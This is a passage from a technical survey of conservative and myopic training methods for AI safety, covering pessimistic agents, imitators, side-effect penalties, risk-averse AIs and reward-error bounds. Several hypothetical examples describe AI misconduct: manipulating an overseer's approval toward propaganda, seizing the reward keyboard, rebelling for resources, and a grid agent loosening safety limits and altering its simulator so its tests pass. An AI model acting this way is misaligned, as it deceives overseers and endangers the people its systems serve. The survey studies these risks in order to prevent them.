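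The reply is convincing for a system whose steps are modest, like a mouse click or a short message. It becomes less convincing as capability grows, because a very capable system might do great harm with one long program or one persuasive letter. The researchers concede that keeping steps short enough may be a severe constraint, and that nobody knows how severe. Shorter steps also make the overseer's job harder, because the value of a small step depends more on what comes after it.

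### A myopically trained model may still plan

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimization, argued in 2020 that myopic training does not necessarily produce myopic thinking. To earn approval for steps that serve a long-term aim, an agent has to work out which steps those are, and the most direct way to do that is to plan. An agent that plans may then have long-term goals of its own, whatever the training objective rewards.

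He supports this with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be any approval function. An agent that plans over the whole task will choose exactly the same actions if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. In the example of the tests, with γ = 1, the converted reward for thorough tests is 5 − 4 = 1 and the one for easy tests is 4 − 9 = −5. Adding the rewards for the program gives totals of 5 and 4, so a far-sighted agent also writes thorough tests. If the two kinds of training favour the same behaviour, myopia does not seem to contribute any safety by itself.

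The calculation also suggests an answer. The converted reward works because it subtracts exactly what the agent would gain later, and nobody would write such a reward without already having the approval function. In practice, developers choose between rewarding results and rewarding steps that seem sensible to an overseer. Defenders of myopic training argue that small mistakes are much more dangerous when developers reward results, because a slightly wrong reward can make seizing power the best strategy, whereas an overseer who sees a step toward seizing power can disapprove of it. The overseer would have to approve a long series of such steps for a dangerous plan to go ahead.

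Ngo answers that these approvals are not independent, because each depends on the same forecast of where the plan is going. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A prediction detailed enough to include the propaganda might persuade the overseer, who would then approve of the opening. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but it would not be enough to train an agent to build a rocket, because the overseer must know months in advance which bolts the design will need.

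This is a strong objection to using MONA where the agent understands much more than its overseer. It is weaker if the overseer can still understand more than the agent, for example with help from AI systems that have more time to think than the agent. The agent can then surprise an unaided human without surprising the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue a long-term goal that its training never rewarded, and they claim only that MONA removes one incentive to do so. Their experiments cannot show how much removing that incentive would help with a more capable agent, because in both language model tasks the agent and its evaluator were versions of the same model, and neither task had more than two steps.

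## Conservative agents that assume the worst or ask for help

A myopically trained agent can still do harm with a single step that nobody has tried before. Designers build conservative agents to avoid such steps. Some of these agents act only if a plan looks acceptable under every hypothesis they still consider plausible, and otherwise ask a person. Others avoid actions that have large effects, or prefer small, likely gains to large, unlikely ones.

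### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized reinforcement learner that assumes the worst case when choosing actions. The agent starts with a large collection of world models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions. Each model has a weight, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

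At every step, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the heaviest ones until their combined weight exceeds β. Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the level of pessimism. Let V(π, ν) be the future reward that model ν predicts for policy π, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent follows the policy that maximizes

min V(π, ν), taken over the models ν it has kept

Suppose a delivery robot gives model A a weight of 0.90 and model B a weight of 0.08, and many other models share the remaining 0.02. Model B predicts that a new shortcut leads to a disaster.

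| Plan | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case, β = 0.85 | Worst case, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shortcut | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Usual route | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.85, the robot keeps only model A and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it must also keep B, so it takes the usual route. If A is right, the usual route scores 0.3 lower than the shortcut.

An agent like this would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a person or trusted policy who chooses an action when the agent asks. To decide whether to ask, the agent samples one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case value is zero.

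If the cautious robot samples model A and a mentor who takes the shortcut, the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks with probability 0.2. If the mentor takes the shortcut and no disaster follows, that rules out model B, and the robot can use the shortcut from then on.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns unprecedented events, meaning events that have not yet happened in the agent's history. For any such event E that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory,

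P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the initial weight of the true world model's "doomsday twin". The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The ratio of the two models' weights therefore stays fixed until E happens. The chance that the true model's weight ever drops to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c, so if β is close enough to 1, the twin probably stays among the models the agent keeps. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a plan with a positive worst case or asks the mentor.

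The designers do not need to describe E or even think of it. If the mentor would never cause a certain catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the designers must set β without knowing w_E, which is smaller for events that take longer programs to recognize. If w_E is 1 in 2,000, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.999995. With β = 0.99, the formula gives no guarantee.

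The theorem also requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter address this requirement by including every model a computer could run within the chosen limits, but this makes the agent itself impossible to run.

Pessimism might also reduce an agent's incentive to tamper with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the rewards into a keyboard, and the agent has one model in which reward is whatever gets typed and another in which it is how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models assigns the seizure a value no higher than its value under the second model, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and do not consider the matter settled.

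### What the performance theorem leaves open

The second result says that, with probability 1,

lim inf ( V(agent's policy) − V(mentor's policy) ) ≥ 0 as time goes to infinity

In the true environment, the agent's pessimistic policy eventually achieves at least as much value as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

The theorem applies only in the long run and doesn't limit how long caution can reduce an agent's performance before then. An agent could do much worse than its mentor for a million steps and still satisfy the theorem. Cohen and Hutter say they know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in environments this general. Bounds on total regret are impossible there, because an environment can contain traps from which no agent recovers.

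The theorem also compares what the agent and the mentor could achieve from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already missed a good opportunity through excessive caution, the comparison leaves out that loss, even if a mentor in charge from the start would have taken the opportunity.

The theorem also doesn't limit how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. The agent can beat its mentor in simple cases. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time at every value of β. In harder environments, Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor because they think, hesitantly, that people "very often" miss patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real. However, the calculation above shows that this level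 of pessimism may be far too low for the safety theorem, and people probably miss patterns that are 99.9995 percent certain less often.

Raising β improves the safety guarantee by a known formula, but the performance guarantee is the same for every β below 1, so these theorems don't give a tradeoff curve between safety and performance. The performance lost by raising β must show up in how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor and how far it then surpasses the mentor, and neither theorem measures those.

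### The pessimistic imitator

An agent that imitates a human and never optimizes a reward can also be pessimistic. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that has a weighted collection of models of the human demonstrator and updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts. At each step, it keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. A smaller α keeps more models.

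For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to act with the probability left over:

probability of action a = min ν(a), over the models ν it has kept

probability of asking = 1 − Σ min ν(a)

Suppose an assistant handles email and has two equally weighted models of its demonstrator. Model A is correct, and the demonstrator never deletes messages.

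| Choice | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Forward | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delete | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | – | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would act on the average and delete one message in twenty. The pessimistic imitator deletes nothing and asks the demonstrator about one message in ten.

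### A KL budget around the imitator

Cohen and colleagues proposed using this imitator as a base policy because an optimizer can exploit the small probabilities that ordinary imitators leave on actions people would never take. As long as the true demonstrator is among the models kept, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger likelihood ratio, so for every policy π,

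KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator)

Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the real demonstrator. In the email example, always deleting has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the Bayesian average, so a budget of 3 nats would allow it, but its divergence from both the demonstrator and the pessimistic imitator is infinite. If α is less than δ times the demonstrator's initial weight, the probability that the demonstrator stays among the models is at least 1 − δ. For an initial weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.00001.

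The budget can also be stricter than necessary. Always replying is 0.36 nats from the demonstrator but 0.51 from the imitator, so a 0.4-nat budget around the imitator would rule it out. Even copying the demonstrator exactly uses 0.11 nats per message. In general, a policy that never asks for help diverges from the imitator by at least ln(1/(1 − θ)) at each step, where θ is the imitator's probability of asking. With θ = 0.1, that is about 0.105 nats, so a total budget of 1 nat would run out after nine messages. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, and ideally it would then ask for help.

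### How often it asks

The main guarantee about human effort is that if θ₁, θ₂, … are the probabilities of asking at successive steps,

θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … is finite

The probability of asking, θ, can't stay above any fixed level forever. If the sum of its cubes over all steps is S, the imitator can have a 10 percent or greater chance of asking on at most 1,000 · S steps. But the total number of questions can still be unlimited. If θ at step t is 1/√t, for example, the sum of cubes is finite, yet the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

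In the email example, the imitator stops asking when it drops model B, and it learns only from the messages it asks about. Each of those messages provides an average of 0.108 nats of evidence for model A. With α = 0.01, the imitator needs odds of 99 to 1 to drop model B, which takes about 43 questions. With α = 0.000001, it needs about 128 questions. Reducing α by a factor of 10,000 only triples the number of questions a human must answer, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/α. This is encouraging, although a realistic imitator would have to distinguish far more than two models.

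Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of her preferences for them and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit if the recommendations were clearly not what that client wanted. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

That is 1.5 percent of all steps, but only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so the travel agent still made about 4 percent of the recommendations herself. The simulation also suits the method unusually well, because her preferences never changed and one of the imitator's models described them exactly.

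### Neither agent is practical as defined

Both agents have to search through enormous collections of programs and track the weight of each. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models. The pessimistic imitator is computable if its models are limited to fast programs, but not on a useful scale. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues called finding a tractable approximation an open problem.

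They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained networks might be a step toward one. The system would use the lowest probability that any network gives each action. But they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. The KL guarantee needs at least one model that gives a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator would never take an action but each of ten networks gives it a probability of 0.001, the minimum is still 0.001, and an optimizer can exploit it.

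Some practical methods from 2025 and 2026 apply pessimism more narrowly, for example by lowering a reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers. These methods can improve performance, but the theorems about unprecedented events and rare actions don't apply to them.

### Attainable utility preservation

Another form of conservatism penalizes side effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes that an agent pursue its main reward while preserving its ability to pursue other rewards. The designers supply several auxiliary reward functions and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward of kind i that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximizes

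R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

R is the proxy reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and we treat each route as a single action. The short route would break a vase, which would make one of two auxiliary goals harder to achieve.

| Action | Proxy reward | Attainable auxiliary rewards | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 20 |
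|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 1.0 | 10 and 4 | 0.97 | 0.70 | −5.00 |
| Long route | 0.9 | 10 and 9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.4, goes around it if λ is between 0.4 and 18, and does nothing if λ is above 18.

The auxiliary rewards need not involve vases. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated ones made agents behave conservatively and effectively in small gridworlds. This works because an action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also affects its ability to pursue the goal the designers intended. The results support the idea, but gridworlds are small enough to calculate every Q, unlike most real tasks.

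The main objection is that the penalty measures the size of a change, so it discourages beneficial changes too. It penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power but also from building anything very useful. The penalty also misses harmful actions that don't affect what the agent could achieve later. The method gives designers no way to choose λ or to predict how often the agent will still do harm.

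Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the practical problems by replacing the Q values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. The system adjusts λ after every step:

new λ = old λ + η · (violation − target rate)

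"Violation" is 1 if the last action did something undesirable and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5 percent and η = 1, a violation raises λ by 0.95 and a step without one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 such steps to cancel out one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations stays at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that a large enough λ eventually prevents violations. In tests on software repair, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. In a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced unethical actions while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both experiments.

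This works for failures that people can notice and survive. The rule responds to violations only after they happen, so it can't protect against a catastrophe that happens only once. It also relaxes whenever nothing goes wrong, so an agent inclined to cause violations will tend to cause as many as the rule allows.

### AI systems that are risk-averse about resources

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a form of conservatism that concerns an AI system's own resources, such as money and computing power. They suggest training systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that a misaligned system would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on seizing control. For an agent with a wealth of w dollars, their main example is

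u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01·w)

This utility can never exceed 1, however large w becomes. Suppose a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of gaining vast resources and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. Its expected utility is at most 0.5. If the agent thinks it has a 51 percent chance of actually receiving a payment of x for cooperating, it prefers to cooperate when

0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01·x)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is about 10 cents a day. An agent that valued every dollar equally would want about 98 percent of what it could win by rebelling.

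More generally, if the agent assigns probability p to being paid and q to a rebellion succeeding, the required offer is 100 · ln( p/(p − q) ) dollars. With p = 0.9, the offer is $81 when q = 0.5 and $450 when q = 0.89. If q is at least p, no payment is large enough.

Lowering the adjustable coefficient from 0.01 to 0.000001 would raise the $394 to about $3.94 million. If the coefficient is too high, the agent might steal a small amount that it is almost sure to get rather than try to earn a larger, less certain amount.

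Thornley and MacAskill argue that this caution need not make a system less useful, because the caution applies only to the system's own wealth. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take sensible risks with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AI systems. They acknowledge that a system's caution could spread beyond its own wealth. For example, a system that cares about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raises the risk of a terrible outcome.

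Developers can safely train this preference only on small gambles, but it has to hold for enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on low-stakes choices. The best methods raised the share of safe choices at astronomical stakes from 2 percent to about 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for a failsafe, since a system that rebels in even a small fraction of cases could be disastrous. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are weak evidence about what a model would do with a real opportunity.

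Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave as if they were always given a written description of a risk-averse character. Their training didn't include the test's format, yet the models did about as well as models trained on it. When the researchers changed the format, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on the original test.

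The same training had some unwanted effects. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of how well it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion. All four models also preferred immediate rewards more strongly than before. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the visible harm was to judgment about risk more than to ability.

The most serious objection is that risk aversion may only delay a takeover attempt. A system nearly certain of success would still rebel, and Thornley and MacAskill agree that payments would not stop it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a critic argues that a less risk-averse system might try too early and fail, which would give people a much clearer warning than a deal with a system that admits to being misaligned. An author replies that a less risk-averse system would attempt a takeover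 only if it had a real chance of success, so waiting for such warnings is dangerous. A misaligned system could also reveal itself more safely, for example by keeping money it was told to give to charity.

The critic still considers risk-averse systems preferable overall, but doubts that risk aversion would survive in a system that was already badly misaligned. The results so far don't resolve this doubt, because neither study tested a model with strong goals of its own and a real chance to act on them.

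A co-author of the proposal commented on Forethought's newsletter that quantilizers are similar in spirit to it. But a risk-averse agent has no cap on likelihood ratios, and may do something extreme if it is sure the plan will work.

### What each kind of caution costs

| Method | Setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | β | Good plans that one plausible model condemns, plus the mentor's time |
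| Pessimistic imitator | α | The demonstrator's time |
| Attainable utility preservation | λ | Useful changes, and at high settings all action |
| Risk-averse AI | Coefficient of risk aversion | Payments, and good gambles if the caution spreads |

Designers can partly trade human time, useful work and safety against one another. If nobody is available to answer questions, the pessimistic imitator has to stop whenever its models disagree. If more people are available, designers can keep more models and get a stronger guarantee for the same amount of useful work. The best performance at a given level of safety therefore depends on how much human help the system can use, which a plot of performance against safety leaves out.

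Even if a fast system rarely asks for help, answering its questions can be a heavy burden. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a second and asks about one in a thousand sends people ten questions every second. Asking is also least useful where a capable system has the most to offer. In an unfamiliar situation, the person may know no more than the system does, and at best the system learns what a person would have done.

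## Limits that apply to any method with an imperfect objective

The methods described so far all lose some performance, possibly because the true reward is unknown rather than because the optimizer is restrained. If so, methods that don't restrain the optimizer would lose some performance too. Several theorems support this explanation, each under assumptions that some methods avoid.

### The price of a worst-case choice

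Suppose an agent has to choose among three actions while two hypotheses about the true reward remain plausible:

| Action | Reward under hypothesis 1 | Reward under hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that prepares for the worst takes B. If hypothesis 1 is true, it earns 8 when it could have earned 10, so it loses 2 by being cautious. It loses nothing if hypothesis 2 is true, because B is then the best action.

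If the −20 were 9 instead, action A would be best under both hypotheses. The cautious agent would then take A and lose nothing by being cautious, even though it still would not know which hypothesis is true.

An agent therefore gives up nothing by being robust when one action is best under every plausible reward. If there is no such action, whatever the agent does will fall short under at least one of them. This applies to any agent that must act before it learns which reward is right, however it decides. Randomizing helps only slightly. In the original problem, taking A with probability 2/29 and B otherwise limits the expected shortfall to 1.86 under either hypothesis, and no other mixture has a lower limit.

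The example also has a tradeoff curve. If the agent takes A with probability x and B otherwise, it earns 8 + 2x on average under hypothesis 1, but its guaranteed average is only 7 − 27x. Each point added to the average under hypothesis 1 lowers the guarantee by 13.5 points. If the −20 were 9, the guarantee would be 7 + 2x, so raising x would increase both averages and there would be no tradeoff.

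Some of the reward the cautious agent gives up is due to its worst-case rule, not to uncertainty. If the −20 were 6, the agent would still take B, giving up 2 points under hypothesis 1 to avoid losing 1 under hypothesis 2. An agent that maximized expected reward would do this only if it thought hypothesis 2 was more than 67 percent likely. With −20, 7 percent would be enough. Preparing for the worst is therefore sensible when the worst is very bad, but it wastes reward when the plausible rewards differ only a little.

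### A KL penalty as a game against an adversary

The drawbacks of a worst-case choice also apply to methods that are not defined in terms of worst cases. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) proved that the policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty is also the best policy in a game against an imaginary adversary. After the agent chooses a policy, the adversary subtracts an amount from the reward of each action. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with these amounts, which limits how much it subtracts.

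Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward the adversary can make. Let Δ(a) be the amount it subtracts from the reward of action a, with a negative Δ(a) meaning that it adds reward. If β is the price of each nat of KL divergence, the adversary can choose any changes that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) · exp( Δ(a)/β ) ≤ 1

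The most damaging choice against a policy π is

Δ(a) = β · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) )

The average of this Δ under π is β times the KL divergence, which is the penalty. A policy's penalized score is therefore the lowest expected reward it can get under any allowed change.

In the toy traffic problem with β = 1, the adversary's best response to the penalized policy is:

| Action | Proxy reward | Adversary's change | Reward after the change | True reward |
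|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 1 | +0.57 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Space cars so that others can merge | 3 | −1.43 | 1.57 | 3 |
| Block the on-ramp | 4 | −2.43 | 1.57 | −5 |

After the adversary's change, every action earns the same, so the agent cannot gain by shifting toward any of them. Ortega and Lee proved that this always happens when the agent and the adversary both play as well as they can.

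The penalized policy is therefore guaranteed 1.57 against this adversary, but its true reward is 1.07. The guarantee fails because the proxy overrates blocking by 9 points, a change the adversary could not have made. Even with no error elsewhere, the sum in the condition is about 82, and the limit is 1.

A more general bound covers errors outside the allowed set. If e(a) is the amount by which the proxy overrates action a, then

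true reward ≥ penalized score − β · ln Σ π₀(a) · exp( e(a)/β )

With β = 1, this bound guarantees only −2.84. With β = 5, it guarantees 1.01, slightly less than the 1.12 that ordinary driving earns. The heavier penalty gives a much better guarantee, but the policy improves little on its base. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, the sum is infinite for every β, so the bound gives no guarantee.

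Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated the tradeoff in a gridworld where an agent earned 5 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. A heavy regularization penalty produced a policy that could withstand large reductions in reward, but it lowered the value of the penalized objective. The agent behaved almost like an ordinary maximizer when the penalty was light, and could then withstand only small changes.

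In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a version of this equivalence for any convex penalty on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, not just for KL divergence. The regularized policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for a worst-case reward chosen by an adversary. The penalty determines which rewards the adversary can choose and how heavily it is penalized for each. Taylor's theorem about quantilizers has the same structure, with an adversary that can place hidden costs anywhere as long as their average under the base policy is k.

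Other researchers have started from a set of plausible rewards and derived the matching penalty, so the derivation works in both directions. This makes it hard to treat staying close to a base policy and preparing for bad rewards as separate approaches with separate losses in performance. But the equivalence assumes a fixed proxy. If designers improve the proxy, they can prepare for smaller errors and use a lighter penalty. Real errors may also be much less harmful than those an adversary would choose, in which case the system gives up some performance for protection it never needs.

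### A lower bound from coverage

An algorithm might avoid these costs by using the proxy in some cleverer way than a penalty does. Huang and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how well any such algorithm can do. For every algorithm that works from a base policy and an imperfect reward model, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ · √( C · ε² )

Regret is the true reward of some good policy minus the true reward of the policy the algorithm produces. As before, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. C is an upper limit on the good policy's average likelihood ratio, so a large C allows for poor coverage. The theorem holds for any C from 16 up to the highest average likelihood ratio that any policy could have.

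The regret is at least ε at C = 16 and at least 10ε at C = 1,600. A small average error on ordinary answers can therefore become a large loss when good answers are rare, because the average hardly reflects how the reward model scores the good ones.

For example, suppose the base policy gives one unusual answer 1 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every answer as 0. The true reward is either 0.5 or −0.5 for the unusual answer and 0 for all others. In both cases the average squared error is 0.01 · 0.25 = 0.0025, so ε = 0.05. An algorithm that gives the unusual answer with probability x has a regret of 0.5 · (1 − x) if the answer is good and 0.5 · x if it is bad. At least one of these is 0.25 or more for every x. The general theorem, with C = 100, guarantees a regret of at least 0.125.

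The proof extends this example to any base policy. It also uses a reward model that scores every answer as 0, so the algorithm learns nothing from the scores. If the algorithm's policy is far from the base policy, there is a true reward under which the answers it favours are bad and the base policy would have done better. If the algorithm's policy is close to the base policy, there is a true reward under which a more distant policy would have done much better. Both true rewards are consistent with the same average error, so the algorithm cannot guard against both.

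This strongly supports the view that the tradeoff is general. The probability x acts much like a quantilizer's setting, although the example assumes nothing about how the algorithm works. The bound is also close to the best possible, because InferenceTimePessimism achieves a regret of the same order with the right setting.

But the theorem concerns the worst case for each algorithm. An algorithm may have less regret on an actual task, where the reward model's scores usually carry some information about which rare answers are good. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be too pessimistic. The proof also uses negative true rewards, although the paper otherwise assumes that rewards are never negative. Replacing the constant score of 0 with a higher one would fix this, as long as the errors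 still fit within the range of possible rewards.

The bound shrinks if developers improve the reward model or start from a base policy that gives good answers more often. It does not apply to an algorithm with another source of information, such as a person who can check the unusual answer. In the example, one correct check would reduce the regret to zero.

### How much improvement a dataset can support

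The reward model's error is an input to the coverage bound. That error depends partly on how many human comparisons developers collected to train the model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support.

Their model has a large pool of possible answers. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or which answers future prompts will make relevant. The base policy picks relevant answers without regard to their true reward. If a policy uses the comparisons and has a KL budget of K nats, its average gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

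σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The first term comes from the KL budget, because raising the average of a normally distributed reward by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where true reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The second term depends on the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average no more than 2pM of these are relevant to a particular prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ · √(2 · ln n) above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with n.

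Suppose developers have 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01. The data term is ln(2,001), or 7.6, so the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations, however large the KL budget is. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit to about 4.45. Doubling the limit from 3.9 to 7.8 would take around 800 trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, a tenfold increase in data raises the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

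This advice is more useful for deciding how a budget should grow than for choosing its size. Nobody has a direct way to measure p for a real dataset. The theory also leaves a gap between what it rules out and what it shows to be possible. The researchers construct a dataset and a proxy for which the achievable gain is proportional to

σ · √( min{ K, ln( p · √(2M) ) } )

In the example above, the data term is 1.5 in this formula and 7.6 in the upper limit. The two limits come within a factor of √2 of each other when the budget and the dataset are very large, but at ordinary sizes they could lead to quite different budgets.

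The theorem also does not show that a larger budget does harm. The proxy in its construction is each answer's average true reward given the comparisons, so its errors are not biased toward the answers it ranks highest. With more optimization, true reward therefore levels off instead of declining. The decline that researchers see in experiments must come from something this model leaves out, such as reward models that are systematically too optimistic about unusual answers.

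### Testing the data law

A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward in the experiments. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter language model to write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and used the large reward model to compare 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached.

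For the smallest proxy, these peaks closely followed a straight line when plotted against √(ln M). The table shows how well this form and three alternatives fitted the results, with 1 being a perfect fit:

| Peak true reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results were similar with the larger proxies and with the exponential weighting that a KL penalty produces. Adding enough noise to change about a third of the comparisons made the fit slightly worse, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies.

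The experiments clearly show that the benefit of more data grows slowly, but they are weaker evidence for the square root in particular. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the curves for ln M and √(ln M) look almost the same. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the comparisons had no noise, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy comparisons. The fits are also for the height of the peak, but a developer choosing a KL budget needs to know where the peak occurs.

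The model's least realistic assumption is that answers are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models generalize. If people consistently prefer answers that cite evidence, a reward model can learn this from a few thousand comparisons and apply it to answers that nobody has compared. The model also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. For all four prompts that the researchers examined, the true rewards had a longer lower tail than upper tail.

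The theorem requires developers to choose the pairs in advance, so its upper limit does not cover developers who choose new comparisons after seeing which answers the system favours. It also does not cover other kinds of information, such as written rules, explanations or automatic checks. Returns from these methods may still diminish, but the theorem does not establish how fast.

### How much information a safe objective needs

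Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy would have to contain before a very capable system could safely maximize it. Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points, the contemporary value and the primordial value. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designers' wishes. The primordial value is the expected true reward when a capable agent knows the environment but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designers want.

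In this model, the contemporary value is well above the primordial value, because an uninformed policy changes little while a capable agent with an arbitrary goal can change a lot. The safety threshold lies between the two values, and any expected true reward below it counts as catastrophic.

One of their examples is a coding agent for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as its human managers run it now. Suppose the proxy rewards few outages and success on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Both measures improve while the risk of a disastrous blackout rises.

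The theorem sets a minimum on how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward to keep a capable agent above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/m) · [ T · log₂(T/u) + (1 − T) · log₂( (1 − T)/(1 − u) ) ]

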